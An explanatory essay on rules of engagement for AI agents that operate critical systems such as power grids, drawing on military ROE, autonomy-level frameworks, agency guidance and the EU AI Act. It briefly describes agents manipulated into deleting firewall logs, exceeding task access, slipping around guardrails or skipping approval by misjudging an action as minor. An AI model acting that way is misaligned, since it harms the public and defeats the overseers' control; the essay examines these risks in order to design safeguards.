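# Rules of Engagement for AI Agents on Critical Systems

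## What it means to give an AI agent authority to act

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions through tools, over several steps, towards a goal. Companies use agents to write and deploy code, answer customers, fill in forms on websites and prepare engineering studies. Some of this work involves critical systems, such as power grids, hospital networks and payment systems, whose failure can seriously harm many people. Rules of engagement for AI agents set out in advance which actions an agent may take alone, which need a person's approval and which it may never take. The phrase comes from the armed forces, where commanders have long had to decide how much a unit may do without asking when it is out of contact with headquarters.

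The question of authority is more pressing for agents than for chatbots. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, says that a chatbot often causes harm when a person acts on its output, whereas an agent can cause harm directly, for instance by breaking into a website.

### How a model comes to change the outside world

AI agents have no settled definition. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote for organisations that deploy agents, describes them by their common features. They plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. The guidance for critical infrastructure from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies focuses on agents that run on large language models, as does most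 of the current debate. For a test they could apply to real products, Staufer and colleagues required, among other things, write access to a computer, a choice among tools and the ability to make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions.

A language model takes in text and produces text, and by itself it changes nothing outside the conversation. To turn it into an agent, a developer supplies a list of tools. Each tool is a small program, with a name and some settings, that does something such as search a database, send a payment or open a circuit breaker. When the model produces a request to use a tool, ordinary software around the model runs the tool if the permissions allow it and returns the result to the model as new text. The model then produces its next request, and the loop continues until the task ends or something stops it. Memory carries information from one session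 to the next, so something an agent read on Monday can affect what it does on Thursday. This is useful, but a false entry can do damage long after it was stored.

An AI agent's authority depends more on its permissions than on its product label. Haufe's *Vom Assistenten zum autonomen Agenten*, a German trade article on agents in grid operation, describes two cases. The research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST has presented an "agent" for grid control rooms that, in its pilots, only reads data and calls fixed analysis programs. By contrast, a pilot project in network planning lets software write into the planning records. The planning software therefore has more power than the control-room agent, although their departments would suggest the opposite.

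Some tools expand what an agent can do far more than others. An agent that can use a browser and a mouse can do nearly anything a person could do at that screen. An agent can also call another agent as a tool, which lets it indirectly use the second agent's permissions.

### Rules of engagement in the armed forces

The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), a reference for military lawyers, reproduces the official American definition of rules of engagement as directives from a competent military authority on when, and within what limits, forces will start or continue fighting. Because real rules are usually secret, Cole, Drew and colleagues (2009) drafted an unclassified model set in the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* that any country could adapt. Their rules also cover where forces position themselves and which capabilities they may use, but not missions or tactical instructions,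 which commanders give through other orders.

National authorities issue the rules, or the governing body of an organisation such as the United Nations issues them with the agreement of the nations involved. In the United States, the Secretary of Defense approves a standing set, and lower-level commanders may add to it for a particular region or mission. A commander may tighten the rules but may not authorise troops to exceed them. An American commander who tightens rules the Secretary has approved must notify the Secretary.

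A government can forbid what the law allows, and governments often do. Some accept less incidental harm to civilians than the law of armed conflict would tolerate. But Cole and colleagues note that policy direction gives no legal authority to use force that the law prohibits. Whether rules of engagement are binding commands or guidance varies from country to country.

Drafters must also decide whether an action is allowed when no rule covers it. Under the Sanremo model, a commander must assume that it is not, except in self-defence. The American standing rules mostly take the opposite approach. Commanders may generally use any available weapon or tactic, and reasonable force, until someone enacts a restriction, though certain operations, tactics and weapons require prior permission from the President, the Secretary or a senior regional commander. Security engineers face the same choice when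 they decide whether to list what a program may do or what it may not. The Sanremo model also has an intermediate option, the retained rule, which permits an action only after a named level of command explicitly approves it, for a single case or for a set period, area or mission.

The rules leave much to judgement. Under the American rules, a unit commander always keeps the right and the obligation to defend the unit, whatever the mission's limits, but may restrict individual soldiers' self-defence. American forces at any level, down to a private at a roadblock, may use the facts known at the time to judge whether an attack is imminent. Commanders also judge how to apply force within the rules. The rules are there to guide these judgements, partly for occasions when no superior can be reached.

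### What carries over to software

Tobias Vestner of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy argued in the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that armed forces could govern their own AI systems through rules of engagement. The rules could limit a system to a geographical zone and a list of tasks, specify the form of human control for each situation, and require operators to refer unexpected events to their superiors. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) includes a working set of rules for a language-model system at a simulated security checkpoint. Operator instructions cannot override the rules, current sensor data must justify any potentially harmful action, and the system defaults to defensive monitoring when someone's intent is ambiguous.

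Most of that would make sense on a civilian system, but the fallback is harder to carry over. At a checkpoint, watching and waiting is usually the safer response to doubt. On a power grid in trouble, waiting may let a blackout spread, so the drafter has to work out a safe default for each action separately.

The military structure of delegation transfers more easily. IMDA recommends that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they hold themselves, just as a commander may tighten the rules but never exceed them. It also recommends least privilege, which means giving a user or program only the access its task needs. A retained rule becomes an approval checkpoint, where the agent must stop until a person agrees to the next action. Discretion, the room to choose among permitted actions without asking, also transfers, partly out of necessity. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI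 Agents* (2025) draws on earlier work to argue that no specification can be precise enough to guarantee how a complex agent will behave. Whoever writes the rules therefore relies on the agent to use some judgement within them, as with soldiers.

An AI agent is easier to govern than a soldier who has a rifle and orders not to fire, because an agent that lacks the tool for an action cannot take it by that route. IMDA therefore prefers access controls that block a tool over written instructions not to use it.

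An AI agent cannot be punished as a soldier can. A soldier who breaks the rules knows beforehand that he may face a court martial, but an agent has no liberty, rank or pay to lose. Its developer can retrain or withdraw it, which may prevent a repetition but holds nobody to account. IMDA holds that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable. This is sensible but leaves a problem described in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026). A regulator may ask who cut off a section of a network when no human acted at that moment and responsibility is spread across designers, vendors, operators and owners.

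The analogy with soldiers also fails because agents can be copied. One soldier's misreading of a rule is usually limited to that soldier, but a company can run a thousand copies of one agent, and all of them may misread the same rule at the same time. Agents can also start other agents for parts of a task, and IMDA notes that identity systems designed around a single individual work poorly for such chains of delegation. It recommends that every agent have its own verifiable identity, tied to a supervising agent, a person or a department, and that permissions not pass from one agent to another.

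A soldier's authority to act in self-defence has no obvious counterpart for an AI agent. Soldiers can protect their unit without a mission rule granting them that authority, but an agent has no such inherent authority. If a grid company wants its agent to protect the network without asking, someone at the company has to grant that power and set its limits.

### Action-space and autonomy

"How much authority does the agent have?" runs together two things that a designer can set separately. The action-space is the set of actions an agent is able to take, fixed by its tools and permissions. Autonomy is the extent to which its design lets it work without a person's involvement. IMDA illustrates the difference with a software engineering agent in four configurations:

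| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| **Less autonomy** | Lists the files in a directory, but needs approval to read any particular file; cannot write files or use the web | Browses the web, reads and changes files, but only with approval at each step or by a fixed procedure |
| **More autonomy** | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a problem; cannot write files or reach outside systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and deploys new features on its own |

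A single scale from "less" to "more" authority would hide the difference between an agent that can read files without approval and one that can change them under supervision. Only the second can damage files, potentially a great many, and its safety depends on the attention of whoever approves each step.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) also treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability, the skill with which an agent performs its tasks. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before every action, while an agent whose only tool is a calculator can run unsupervised all day. So a developer cannot justify high autonomy by pointing to the model's capability.

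The separation between autonomy and skill is not quite as clean as they suggest. A developer can always make a capable agent stop and ask, but an agent without the necessary skill will fail if left alone with anything beyond a narrow task. Their proposed measure of autonomy is also partly a measure of skill, because it grades an agent by how little help it needs to pass a set of tasks.

### Five roles for the user

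Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by what is left for the user to do. They vary only the user's role and keep the model, tools, computer and request constant. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

At Level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans the work and does most of it while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request. At Level 2 the user is a *collaborator*. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and the two divide the tasks, though the user can take over the agent's tasks at any time. At Level 3 the user is a *consultant*, who gives advice and preferences while the agent plans and does most of the work. The user can pause the agent and ask for changes but may be unable to take over its work.

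At Level 4, the user is an *approver*, whom the agent contacts only when it cannot resolve an obstacle, such as a missing password, or when a consequential action needs approval. A Level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the final report, whereas a Level 4 agent picks a format and asks for confirmation. At Level 5, the user is an *observer*, who can read activity logs and use an emergency off-switch but cannot otherwise influence the work.

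The step from Level 4 to Level 5 is sometimes smaller than it looks on paper. Feng and colleagues point out that if an agent needs only a user's simple approval to do something dangerous, its risks are close to those of an agent that needs no approval.

Actual products rarely sit at one level. Staufer and colleagues placed chat assistants mostly at Levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at Levels 4 and 5. On platforms where businesses build their own agents, a person makes most of the decisions during design (Levels 1 and 2), but the finished agent often runs at Levels 3 to 5, triggered by an incoming email or a database change with nobody present. A manager who took part in the design stage could easily overestimate how much supervision the agent gets afterwards. Grid engineers have a separate scale of six levels, from manual operation to full automation, which Haufe says the German engineering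 association VDE described in 2020.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

The five levels describe a whole working relationship. For any single action, what often matters most is when the person comes in.

When a person *approves each action*, the agent must wait for their approval before it acts. Few products require approval for every action. In the survey by Staufer and colleagues, agents that work through a programmer's command line asked for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands, while browser agents that sought approval did so only for high-risk steps such as logging in or paying.

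Someone who *watches and can intervene* lets the agent proceed and steps in if something looks wrong. Five of the 30 products offered a "watch mode" for critical actions. This protects people only if the watcher notices the problem and can stop it before the harm is done, which also requires a usable stop control. Twenty products documented a way to pause or stop the agent. Four that act autonomously documented none, and on some business platforms the only option was to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. On a hospital network, that could be as costly as the original fault. (The survey relied on public information and did not test the products, so some of these controls may exist without documentation.)

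A person who *reviews afterwards* depends on what the software recorded, and only ten of the 30 products provided detailed traces of the agent's actions with its visible reasoning. Review cannot undo a payment or a power cut, but it can prevent further mistakes and help establish who should be held accountable.

An organisation can combine all three. Level 5 in Feng and colleagues' scheme already combines review with an off-switch, which is a very blunt form of intervention.

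### An invented example: the grid company's agent

The following case is invented, and later sections return to it. A company runs a region's electricity network. Operators work in its control room around the clock, and the company has connected an AI agent to their systems. The agent can do four things.

An AI agent on a power grid can **read sensor data** (line loads, voltages and circuit breaker positions), which changes nothing on the network. It can also **propose a switching plan**, a list of breakers to open and close in order, which a human operator then carries out or rejects. The agent still operates no equipment, but a tired operator may carry out a bad plan.

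An AI agent can **reconnect a line** by closing a breaker itself. Customers get their power back sooner if the line is sound, but closing the breaker could kill someone if a repair crew is still working on it. The agent can also **cut power to a district** to prevent a wider blackout. That is certain to harm some people, perhaps including patients who depend on medical equipment at home, to protect a larger number from a blackout that might not have happened.

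Reconnecting a line and cutting power are both high-impact actions, meaning that an error would be damaging or hard to undo. Many grids already have relays that automatically disconnect customers when the supply frequency falls below a preset value. A relay has no discretion, whereas the agent would choose which district to cut and when. Yazdinejad and colleagues likewise distinguish agentic defence from ordinary automation by whether the system selects among several permitted responses.

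The example goes further than utilities have gone in the cases described here. T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies* reports that the American utility Duke Energy uses agents in studies of new connections to its grid, while engineers make all the final decisions. Amazon says data preparation for these studies has fallen from about two weeks to hours. According to Yazdinejad and colleagues, automated cyber defences on grids currently tend to act only on the computer network, and physical switching without human authorisation is prohibited. But they also explain that a company might want to go further because a grid may need to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds, faster than any operator could approve it.

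The company can therefore leave the tool for cutting power out of the agent's action-space, or include it and set the agent's autonomy separately. For example, the agent might need the shift supervisor's approval to reconnect a line but be allowed to cut power for up to a fixed number of customers on its own.

There are four competing views on how to make those choices. Under the first, a human must decide every consequential action, so the agent may read and propose, and an operator does the rest. Under the second, authority should match the risk of each action and grow with evidence of safe performance. This approach draws on tools such as IMDA's risk factors and the autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose. Under the third, agents could act at machine speed within automated limits, which software or hardware enforces whatever the agent decides, because some emergencies are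 over before a person can respond. Under the fourth, an agent could do only what an identifiable person or company will be legally responsible for.

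## The view that a human must decide every consequential action

On the most restrictive of the four views, an AI agent should take a consequential action only after a person with the time and power to refuse has decided that it should. Someone can hold this view without thinking agents are incompetent. An agent that was right 999 times in 1,000 would still need approval if the remaining error could kill a repair worker.

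### The argument

The argument starts with irreversible actions, which a human must check before the agent takes them. A bank can sometimes recall a payment, and an engineer can restore a file from a backup. But if an agent energizes a power line while someone is working on it, reviewing the logs afterward can only help protect future crews.

The second premise is that agents fail in ways nobody can yet predict. If engineers knew exactly when an agent would go wrong, they could block those cases in software and let it act without approval the rest of the time. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, give two reasons to doubt that engineers can predict this. Operations that look safe individually may combine to cause harm, and it can be unclear whether an agent will find a way around a guardrail.

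The third premise is that only a person can answer for a decision. People whose electricity is deliberately cut can reasonably expect an explanation from somebody who could have chosen otherwise. Feng and colleagues report the concern that accountability becomes harder to trace as AI systems act more autonomously. Mitchell and colleagues add that philosophers commonly explain an action by the beliefs, desires and reasons of whoever performed it, and that AI agents are not known to have such mental states.

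All three premises are needed. Without the first, a company could let the agent act and correct its mistakes later. Without the second, it could list the safe cases in advance. Without the third, it could have another AI agent approve the actions.

The third premise is the weakest. A railway company answers for its automatic signals even though no employee approves each change, and IMDA similarly places accountability on the organisations that deploy agents. Supporters who argue that a person must decide each action because someone must answer for it also have to assume that nobody can properly answer for a decision they never considered. That assumption is persuasive for cutting off a district with a hospital in it, but much less so for restarting a print server. The argument also assumes that the person deciding will catch a useful share of the agent's mistakes, which depends on how well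 people review requests in practice.

### Mitchell and colleagues' narrower ban

Mitchell and colleagues, writing at the AI company Hugging Face, supply much of this argument but conclude only that developers should not build fully autonomous agents. They rank systems on five levels by how much the model controls the program around it. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, a "router" chooses between paths that a developer has written. At the third, a "tool call" system chooses a tool and its settings. At the fourth, a "multi-step agent" also controls which steps to take and when to stop, though people still determine which functions exist. At the fifth, a "fully autonomous agent" writes and runs new code.

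To reach that position, they collected descriptions of agents from product pages, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, and considered how each level of autonomy would affect values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They concluded that risks to safety, security and privacy grow with autonomy, and that benefits to efficiency and assistance may grow too. They found no clear benefit from full autonomy and many foreseeable harms. They did not measure how often systems at each level cause damage, so their finding is best read as a claim that an agent has more ways to go wrong when it can do more without asking.

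The grid company's agent has four fixed tools, which makes it a multi-step agent on this scale, so the proposed ban would not affect it even if it could black out a district on its own. A coding assistant that writes and runs a harmless script, however, seems to belong in the highest category. Mitchell and colleagues are not quite consistent about this. Their table of levels puts any system that creates and executes code in that category, but elsewhere they reserve "fully autonomous" for systems that can do so "beyond predefined constraints", which might exclude an assistant confined to a sealed test environment. Which definition applies matters because agents that write and run code are now ordinary products.

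Anyone who wants a human to decide every consequential action can use their premises but needs to draw the line differently, based on an action's effects. Mitchell and colleagues come close to this when they call human judgment essential, "particularly for high-stakes decisions".

Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared warning systems and discovered the error. The case supports human checking, but an operator who sees only the agent's own summary of the situation couldn't check it this way, because there would be no second source to compare it with.

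### What six cybersecurity agencies advise

The closest thing to official support for the view is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, non-binding advice that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with two American partners and one each from Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), the American agency responsible for protecting infrastructure from cyberattack, announced it on 1 May 2026.

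The agencies sort the dangers into five kinds and illustrate each with an invented scenario:

| Kind of risk | What goes wrong | The agencies' scenario |
|---|---|---|
| **Privilege** | An agent has more access than its task needs | An attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent, then alters contracts and approves payments with the agent's access |
| **Design and configuration** | Poor setup leaves gaps before the agent starts work | A customer-support agent keeps relying on permissions checked only at start-up, so an attacker can reach account functions |
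| **Behaviour** | An agent acts in a way nobody intended, or someone manipulates it | An insider asks an agent that installs software updates to "clean up" the firewall logs too, and it deletes them |
| **Structural** | Faults spread through connected agents and tools | One agent produces false output under strain, and others accept it as true |
| **Accountability** | Nobody can establish what caused an action | Several agents jointly handle a payment, and the logs do not show which one made the error |

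A human decision would help with some of these more than others. A security engineer who had to approve the deletion of firewall logs would probably ask why. The structural case is harder because the approver sees only the last request in a chain, and a false reading passed along by three agents looks like any other. The agencies recommend checking the critical parts of an agent's output against multiple sources, which gives the approver some of what the officers had in 1980.

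Their general advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Taken literally, this would keep an agent away from circuit breakers even with approval.

Yet the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also explain how to supervise high-impact actions, which an agent restricted to low-risk tasks would never take. One reason is that an agent cleared for minor work might move into riskier work by itself, and the agencies want human control points to prevent this. But they also recommend increasing an agent's independence in steps, and they suggest that several agents could jointly approve moderate-stakes actions, with a person added when the stakes are high. Both ideas fit better with the view that authority should match risk.

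The agencies' most useful rule is that system designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. If a Level 4 agent judges which actions are consequential, the same misunderstanding that leads it to a bad action can also keep it from requesting approval. The agent in the firewall scenario might well classify deleting old logs as housekeeping. A checkpoint in the software around the model avoids this problem because it holds every deletion request, however the model describes it.

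The agencies' examples of actions that need a checkpoint are system resets, network egress (sending data out of an organisation's own network) and the deletion of critical records. IT departments do all three routinely, so an agent could easily do one during ordinary work. A reset interrupts a service that people may be relying on. Nobody can recall data once it has reached an outsider, and deleting records can destroy the evidence of what happened.

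The examples also leave the operator to decide which network egress needs approval. An agent sends data out every time it searches the web, and if a company required approval for every search, employees would soon click "yes" without looking. In practice, the operator has to approve certain destinations and kinds of data in advance and require human approval for everything else.

### The duty of human oversight in the EU AI Act

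Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will legally require human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to trust an automated system more than its record warrants), disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

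The duty applies to critical infrastructure through Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list includes AI systems intended as safety components in managing critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. An agent that switches lines to prevent a dangerous overload could well qualify, but one that drafts connection studies probably would not. The Act's preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity, so an agent used only to cut off a hacked substation may fall outside the duty, even though it could affect customers.

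Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve each action. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, and a control-room operator who watches the agent and can stop it might be enough. The article is stricter only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where in most cases two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. European legislators could have applied a similar rule to power grids but did not.

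The duty also does not apply yet. High-risk systems in Annex III originally had a deadline of 2 August 2026, according to itcko's *EU AI Omnibus*. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the EU's amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that this law delays the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 14. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the new date for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027. Until then, a European grid company can run such an agent without any duty under Article 14, although other safety law still applies.

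### Human judgment over weapons

Supporters often cite military practice as a precedent, since armed forces have had to decide how much killing to leave to machines. The main American policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

This standard is weaker than it sounds. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that it does not require a person to decide on each attack (a "human in the loop"). Someone must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate autonomously. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) also notes that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

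The directive does require approval of the weapon itself. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the forces can use it. A substantially changed version must go through the process again. Some systems are exempt, including supervised ones that defend bases, vehicles or ships against incoming weapons when an attack is too fast or too large to handle otherwise. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or obtain further input from an operator.

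Under this approach, a grid operator's senior managers could certify the agent, and a shift supervisor could switch it on for one region on one stormy night. The agent could then cut power on its own within those limits. The directive is therefore a better precedent for the view that agents should act inside automated limits than for this one. It also covers only weapon systems and excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it would not apply to an agent running a military base's electricity supply.

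A newer Pentagon rule deals more directly with AI on critical systems and is closer to this view. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since 8 September 2026 the department has required a person to review and approve every AI-generated change to security-critical or safety-critical functions in its software.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That period ended on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version. The law requires the Secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) had asked the Secretary what safeguards would accompany any revision that curtailed human judgment,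 and also raised the possibility of shortened testing.

According to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, an April 2026 revision of American targeting doctrine describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. These statements can both be true, since the doctrine describes the future and the official described current practice.

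Congress may put the human-judgment standard into law. A Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill would do so and would add requirements including a way for people to intervene or end an attack, manual control as a fallback, and records of how the system selected its targets (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). By 17 November, the House had passed its own, less detailed version, the full Senate had not taken up the committee's bill, and staff were negotiating a compromise (Greenberg Traurig, *Defense Readout*, 2026). If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, the bills expire.

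### Human control of nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons provide a stricter precedent. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. All three premises apply fully here. Nobody can undo a launch, the world has no experience of how an AI system would handle a real nuclear crisis, and people everywhere would want to know who gave the order. The decision is also so rare that requiring a human to make it has almost no effect on everyday efficiency. A grid operator, by contrast, may have to approve dozens of switching actions in a single storm.

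The Lima statement was a political commitment, with no treaty text and no means of verification. A framework that accompanied Biden's National Security Memorandum-25 in October 2024 barred US agencies from using AI to remove the human from actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. The White House memorandum of June 2026 rescinds that memorandum "and associated guidance", and its public text does not mention nuclear weapons. The change appears to remove one of the written rules that gave the commitment effect within the United States, though it does not withdraw what the United States told China.

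The Senate committee's bill would prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Liang reports that it would not ban AI from nuclear targeting. A president could therefore make the final decision personally while relying on AI for much of the information behind it. Similarly, a control-room operator could approve an agent's plan using data that the agent selected.

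### Who defines "high-impact"?

Critics can object that the view depends on the word "consequential", which nobody has defined. The six agencies give three examples of high-impact actions and leave each organisation to classify the rest. A company that wants faster service or fewer night-shift staff has a reason to classify an action as minor. It could then claim that a human decides every consequential action, even though its agent does nearly everything alone.

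The Pentagon's experience suggests that the danger is real. Liang notes that the "appropriate levels" standard has lacked a clear definition, and a separate set of Pentagon principles for responsible AI has had uneven results. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, which the principles encourage. The sample was small and some projects were at an early stage, but these officials were the best placed to know about their own projects.

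Supporters reasonably reply that no central authority could write the complete list, because the effect of an action depends on where and when it happens. Opening a particular breaker may be harmless on a mild Sunday and dangerous during a heatwave when the neighbouring line is down. The agencies therefore tell organisations to classify each action by its potential impact, its likelihood and how easily it can be reversed. If the operator does this in advance, an auditor can read and dispute the written classifications, but if the agent classifies actions as it goes, there may be nothing to inspect until after harm has occurred.

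That reply works only if somebody outside the company inspects the classification. The view is much stronger with a minimum list that operators can add to but not shorten, such as the Senate bill's ban on AI launch decisions.

A harder version of the objection is that harm may come from a series of actions, none of them high-impact. Mitchell and colleagues make this point about agents in general. On a power grid, a dozen small load transfers could each look harmless but together overload a line, and an operator who reviewed them one at a time would approve them all. The best response is to have the operator approve the complete plan, including its predicted effect on the network, and to require new approval if the agent departs from it.

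### Agents are already inside critical infrastructure

The other objection is that the view has come too late. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence and support mission-critical capabilities. CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents* reports that most organisations give agents far more access than they can safely monitor or control. The guidance it covers warns about excessive access but contains no count of organisations, so "most" is hard to check.

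An agent can work in critical infrastructure without having authority over anything critical. At Duke Energy, engineers already keep the final decisions, as this view recommends. Some companies have given agents more authority, but that does not show that they were right to. A company can withdraw an agent's access to a tool and still keep using the agent.

A company that has reorganised its work around an agent may no longer have enough trained people to take over if the agent is withdrawn, and withdrawing it suddenly could itself interrupt the service. The company also cannot require human approval for the actions of agents it does not know it has. The agencies recommend keeping a registry of every authorised agent, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and denying access to any that are not listed. Many operators would have to complete that inventory before introducing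 any rule about approval.

The objection therefore counts against an immediate ban more than against the view itself. An operator could remove the most dangerous permissions first and train staff before removing the others.

### What the grid company's agent could do

Under this view, the grid company might write the following rules:

| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| **Read sensor data** | The agent may do this alone, over data connections that the company has approved |
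| **Propose a switching plan** | The agent may do this alone; an operator checks the plan against the control room's own displays before carrying it out |
| **Reconnect a line** | An operator decides, after confirming with the repair crew that nobody is working on that line |
| **Cut power to a district** | The shift supervisor decides |

Even reading data can require approval. If the agent's model runs on another company's computers, every reading leaves the grid company's network, and the agencies list network egress among the actions that need a checkpoint. The grid company would have to approve that connection and the kinds of data it may carry.

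For the last two actions, the company can withhold the tools from the agent or place an approval checkpoint in front of them. A person decides in both cases, but a fault in the checkpoint could let an unapproved command through. Withholding the tools is therefore safer, and the only loss is the short time an operator needs to carry out the decision.

If the company does use checkpoints, each approval should cover one action and expire quickly. The agencies warn about stale permissions in their discussion of design risks. A grid can change within minutes, so permission granted at 2:00 to reconnect a line should not still be valid at 2:40 if another line has failed since.

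Under this view, the grid's automatic relays can stay even though no person approves each cut they make, because the second premise, unpredictable failure, hardly applies to such a simple device.

These rules cause delays. When an undamaged power line trips at three in the morning, the agent may identify it as safe to reconnect within seconds, but customers wait until an operator has reached the repair crew by phone. The company may well accept that delay for reconnections. A delay is harder to accept when a fault is spreading faster than the supervisor can read the agent's request, because the relays are then the only protection left, and they cannot give priority to the district with the hospital.

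## The view that authority should match risk and grow with evidence

A company that requires approval for everything its agent does will have employees spending their days approving harmless actions, but one that never requires approval will eventually let through a seriously harmful one. People who want authority to match risk therefore think the approval rule should depend on the action. An agent might reset passwords on its own, need an engineer's approval to repair a database, and have no access to the firewall. They also want graduated autonomy, widening an agent's authority in steps as evidence accumulates that it performs safely. The six cybersecurity agencies also recommend graduated autonomy, despite their general caution.

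### Why one rule does not suit every action

A strict approval rule can make oversight less effective. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a dilemma in which too many approval requests cause approval fatigue, where users pay less attention and start to click "approve" by reflex, while too few allow irreversible damage. The paper proposes blocking dangerous actions outright, approving low-risk ones automatically and sending only the rest to a person.

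Someone who wants a human to decide every consequential action could accept most of that, since they would exempt harmless actions anyway. But they would require a human decision however well the agent had performed, while on this view enough evidence of good performance can allow the agent to take at least some consequential actions without one.

A hospital lets a junior surgeon operate alone only after supervised operations, and only on the kinds of operation she has already done well. Users seem to treat agents similarly. Students in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) trusted a general-purpose agent task by task, and appeared to withdraw trust when an action was irreversible and other people would see it. This is evidence about what people are comfortable with, which may differ from what is safe, but it suggests that a single autonomy setting for a whole agent is too coarse.

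More autonomy also changes what can go wrong. According to *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), an agent that only advises the engineers who run a computer network mostly wastes their time or misleads them. An agent that acts on the network can make unsafe changes and then fail to reverse them. More autonomy is therefore acceptable only with stronger checks, better evidence and a clear trigger for undoing a change. (This is a design rule and nobody has measured the effect.)

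### Singapore's risk factors

Singapore has worked this approach out in more detail than most governments. It launched its framework for agents at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). IMDA published version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies.

IMDA treats risk as a combination of impact, meaning how bad an error would be, and likelihood. It lists factors that raise each:

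| Raises the impact of an error | Raises the likelihood of an error |
|---|---|
| Work with little tolerance for mistakes, such as payments | Freedom to plan the work instead of following a set procedure |
| Access to sensitive data | A complex task with many steps |
| Access to outside systems, which the agent could disrupt or leak data to | Exposure to outside systems, which may contain malicious instructions |
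| Power to change data, or a wide range of tools | An agent that another company supplies or runs |
| Actions that are hard to reverse | Several agents that interact or make decisions together |

The table lists access to outside systems as a factor in both the likelihood and the severity of errors, so removing that access reduces both. Autonomy is listed only under likelihood. A company that makes its agent follow a fixed procedure will probably see fewer errors, but if the agent is able to delete the customer database, a single error could still erase all of it.

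IMDA attaches no weights to these factors, so two companies could use the same list and reach opposite conclusions about the same agent. It also leaves each organisation to decide whether the risk that remains after precautions is tolerable.

It is more specific about approval and suggests four kinds of action that might need it. **High-stakes actions** include editing sensitive data and making final decisions in medicine or law. **Irreversible actions** include permanent deletion, payments and messages to other people. **Unusual actions** are ordinary kinds of action that look odd in the circumstances, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. **User-defined actions** are those for which a cautious user adds an extra checkpoint, such as purchases above a certain price.

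No list of forbidden commands would catch unusual actions, so software has to compare each action with normal behaviour and stop the agent when the difference is large. This works only if somebody knows what normal behaviour looks like, which is harder to know for a power grid during a storm than for a delivery business.

### How Dayos sorted its IT tickets

Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, gave IMDA a worked example. The company replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent that reads every internal request and either resolves it or passes it to a human. The change took 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees.

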